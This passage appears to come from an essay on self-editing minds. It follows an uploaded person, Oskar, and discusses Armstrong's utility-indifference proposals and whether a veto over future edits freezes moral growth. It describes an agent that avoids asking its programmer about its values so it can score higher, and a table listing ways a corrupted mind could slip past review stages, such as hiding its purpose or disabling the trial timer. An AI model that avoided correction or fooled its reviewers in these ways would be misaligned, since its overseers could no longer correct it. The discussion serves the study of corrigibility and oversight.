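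In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has already worked out that its programmer would answer "cake" if asked which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, for a score of only 1, so it avoids asking.

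Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent's actions must not change the probability it expects, on average, to assign to each set of values. If the agent knows the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that cakes are good, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The condition also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets it.

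His second remedy compensates the agent for each change. When its values change from u to v, its score becomes

score by v − expected score by v after the change + expected score by u if the change had failed.

Suppose the agent would expect a score of 6 if it kept its present values, u. If it expects 9 by the new values, v, the correction makes its total 9 − 9 + 6 = 6, and if it expects only 2, the total is 2 − 2 + 6 = 6. It therefore has no reason to block the change, hurry it along or steer it towards values that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u fully until the change and v fully afterwards.

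Armstrong admits that an indifferent agent may not look after the machinery that updates its values, and that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Indifference would also be a problem for Oskar because he resists bad edits out of concern for which values he ends up with, and an indifferent mind wouldn't resist them. Armstrong wants the agent to be indifferent only to authorised changes, so somebody must first decide which changes are authorised. Oskar also has no utility function to which anyone could add the correction. The most he can do is let Marta choose the dates and questions for his reviews, which gives him fewer chances to steer them.

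### Reducing anger, from proposal to approval

Oskar has begun shouting at colleagues who have never met Petra, and he proposes to cut his anger by 30%. He writes down the change, his reasons and the effects he expects, and answers his hundred questions about difficult situations. Marta keeps the answers. He saves a copy of himself and tells her when to restore it. Over the next month he approves the proposal on three dates that she picks.

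He then takes two weeks off work and tries the edit with a timer set to end it. He sleeps well and apologises to a colleague. Before the edit lapses, he answers the questions again and writes that he would like to keep it. Nine answers have changed. Seven concern petty quarrels, as he had hoped, but in the other two he no longer speaks up when a manager humiliates a junior employee.

Once his old settings return, Oskar thinks those two answers are cowardly. He proposes a 15% cut instead, which has to go through every stage again because it is a different edit. This time only four answers change, all about petty quarrels. A copy he made two years ago, which now lives independently, has agreed to review his edits and doesn't veto this one. Marta agrees and uses her key.

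| Stage | What it can catch | How a corrupted endorser could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal and answers | Effects he hadn't considered | He hides his real purpose, or his answers already reflect altered values |
| Saved copy | A botched edit | The copy contains the same corruption |
| Three approvals over a month | A passing rage | A lasting corruption approves every time |
| Two-week trial | Side effects and regret | The edited Oskar behaves well until the trial ends, or disables the timer |
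| Decision after the edit lapses | A contented but worse self | The values that return are the corrupted ones |
| Older copy's veto | Drift since the copy was made | The corruption is older than the copy |
| Marta's key | Faults that all the Oskars share | He deceives her, or she shares the fault |

Corruption that came before the whole procedure appears again and again in the last column, so adding more copies of Oskar helps less than it seems to. Suppose that three of his reviews each miss a bad edit 20% of the time, independently of one another. All three would miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that an old corruption makes every Oskar approve, the total becomes

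0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%.

A fourth Oskar who also misses 20% of bad edits would reduce this only to about 5.2%. If Marta is no more perceptive than he is but doesn't share the corruption, adding her instead reduces it to

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.2%.

The numbers are invented, but an independent reviewer would still have an advantage if they were somewhat different. This assumes that Marta really is independent. If Oskar chose her because she always agrees with him, her review is closer to a fourth Oskar's than to an independent one.

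### Whether a veto for the past freezes moral growth

This procedure would protect a callous Oskar just as well. Suber worried that letting earlier decisions constrain later ones would slow development, and lawyers have the same worry about constitutions. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) ask whether shielding a constitution's core makes the constitution more resilient or stops it from adapting, since "what doesn't bend often breaks". The French constitution of 1791, which banned amendments for ten years, collapsed within a year.

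Suppose a callous upload gives an unedited copy of himself a veto over future edits, then takes a job on Nadia's crisis line. After some years he starts to care about the callers and wants an edit that would make him care more. His copy thinks this is sentimental and refuses. The upload and everyone who calls him would have been better off without the veto.

The veto covers only edits, so he can still become kinder by listening to people, as humans have to. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. If something in his wiring limits how much he can care, an edit may be the only way past it.

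A temporary veto would be less of an obstacle. The copy could delay an edit for a year and ask for reasons, but could not refuse it forever. Suber discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Most people Suber discussed it with would stop the man, explain the danger, and let him cross if he still wanted to. Delaying a good edit for a year does have drawbacks, some of which fall on the callers. The delay seems justified when an edit would be hard to undo, but excessive for a trial that will lapse in two weeks anyway.

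It also helps if the veto holder can learn. If the upload changed because of what he heard from callers, his copy can listen to some calls too. That won't always be practical. Someone learning to love classical music can't fully explain to her earlier self what she hopes to hear in it, so she would have to take her copy to the concerts, and after a year the copy might still not enjoy them.
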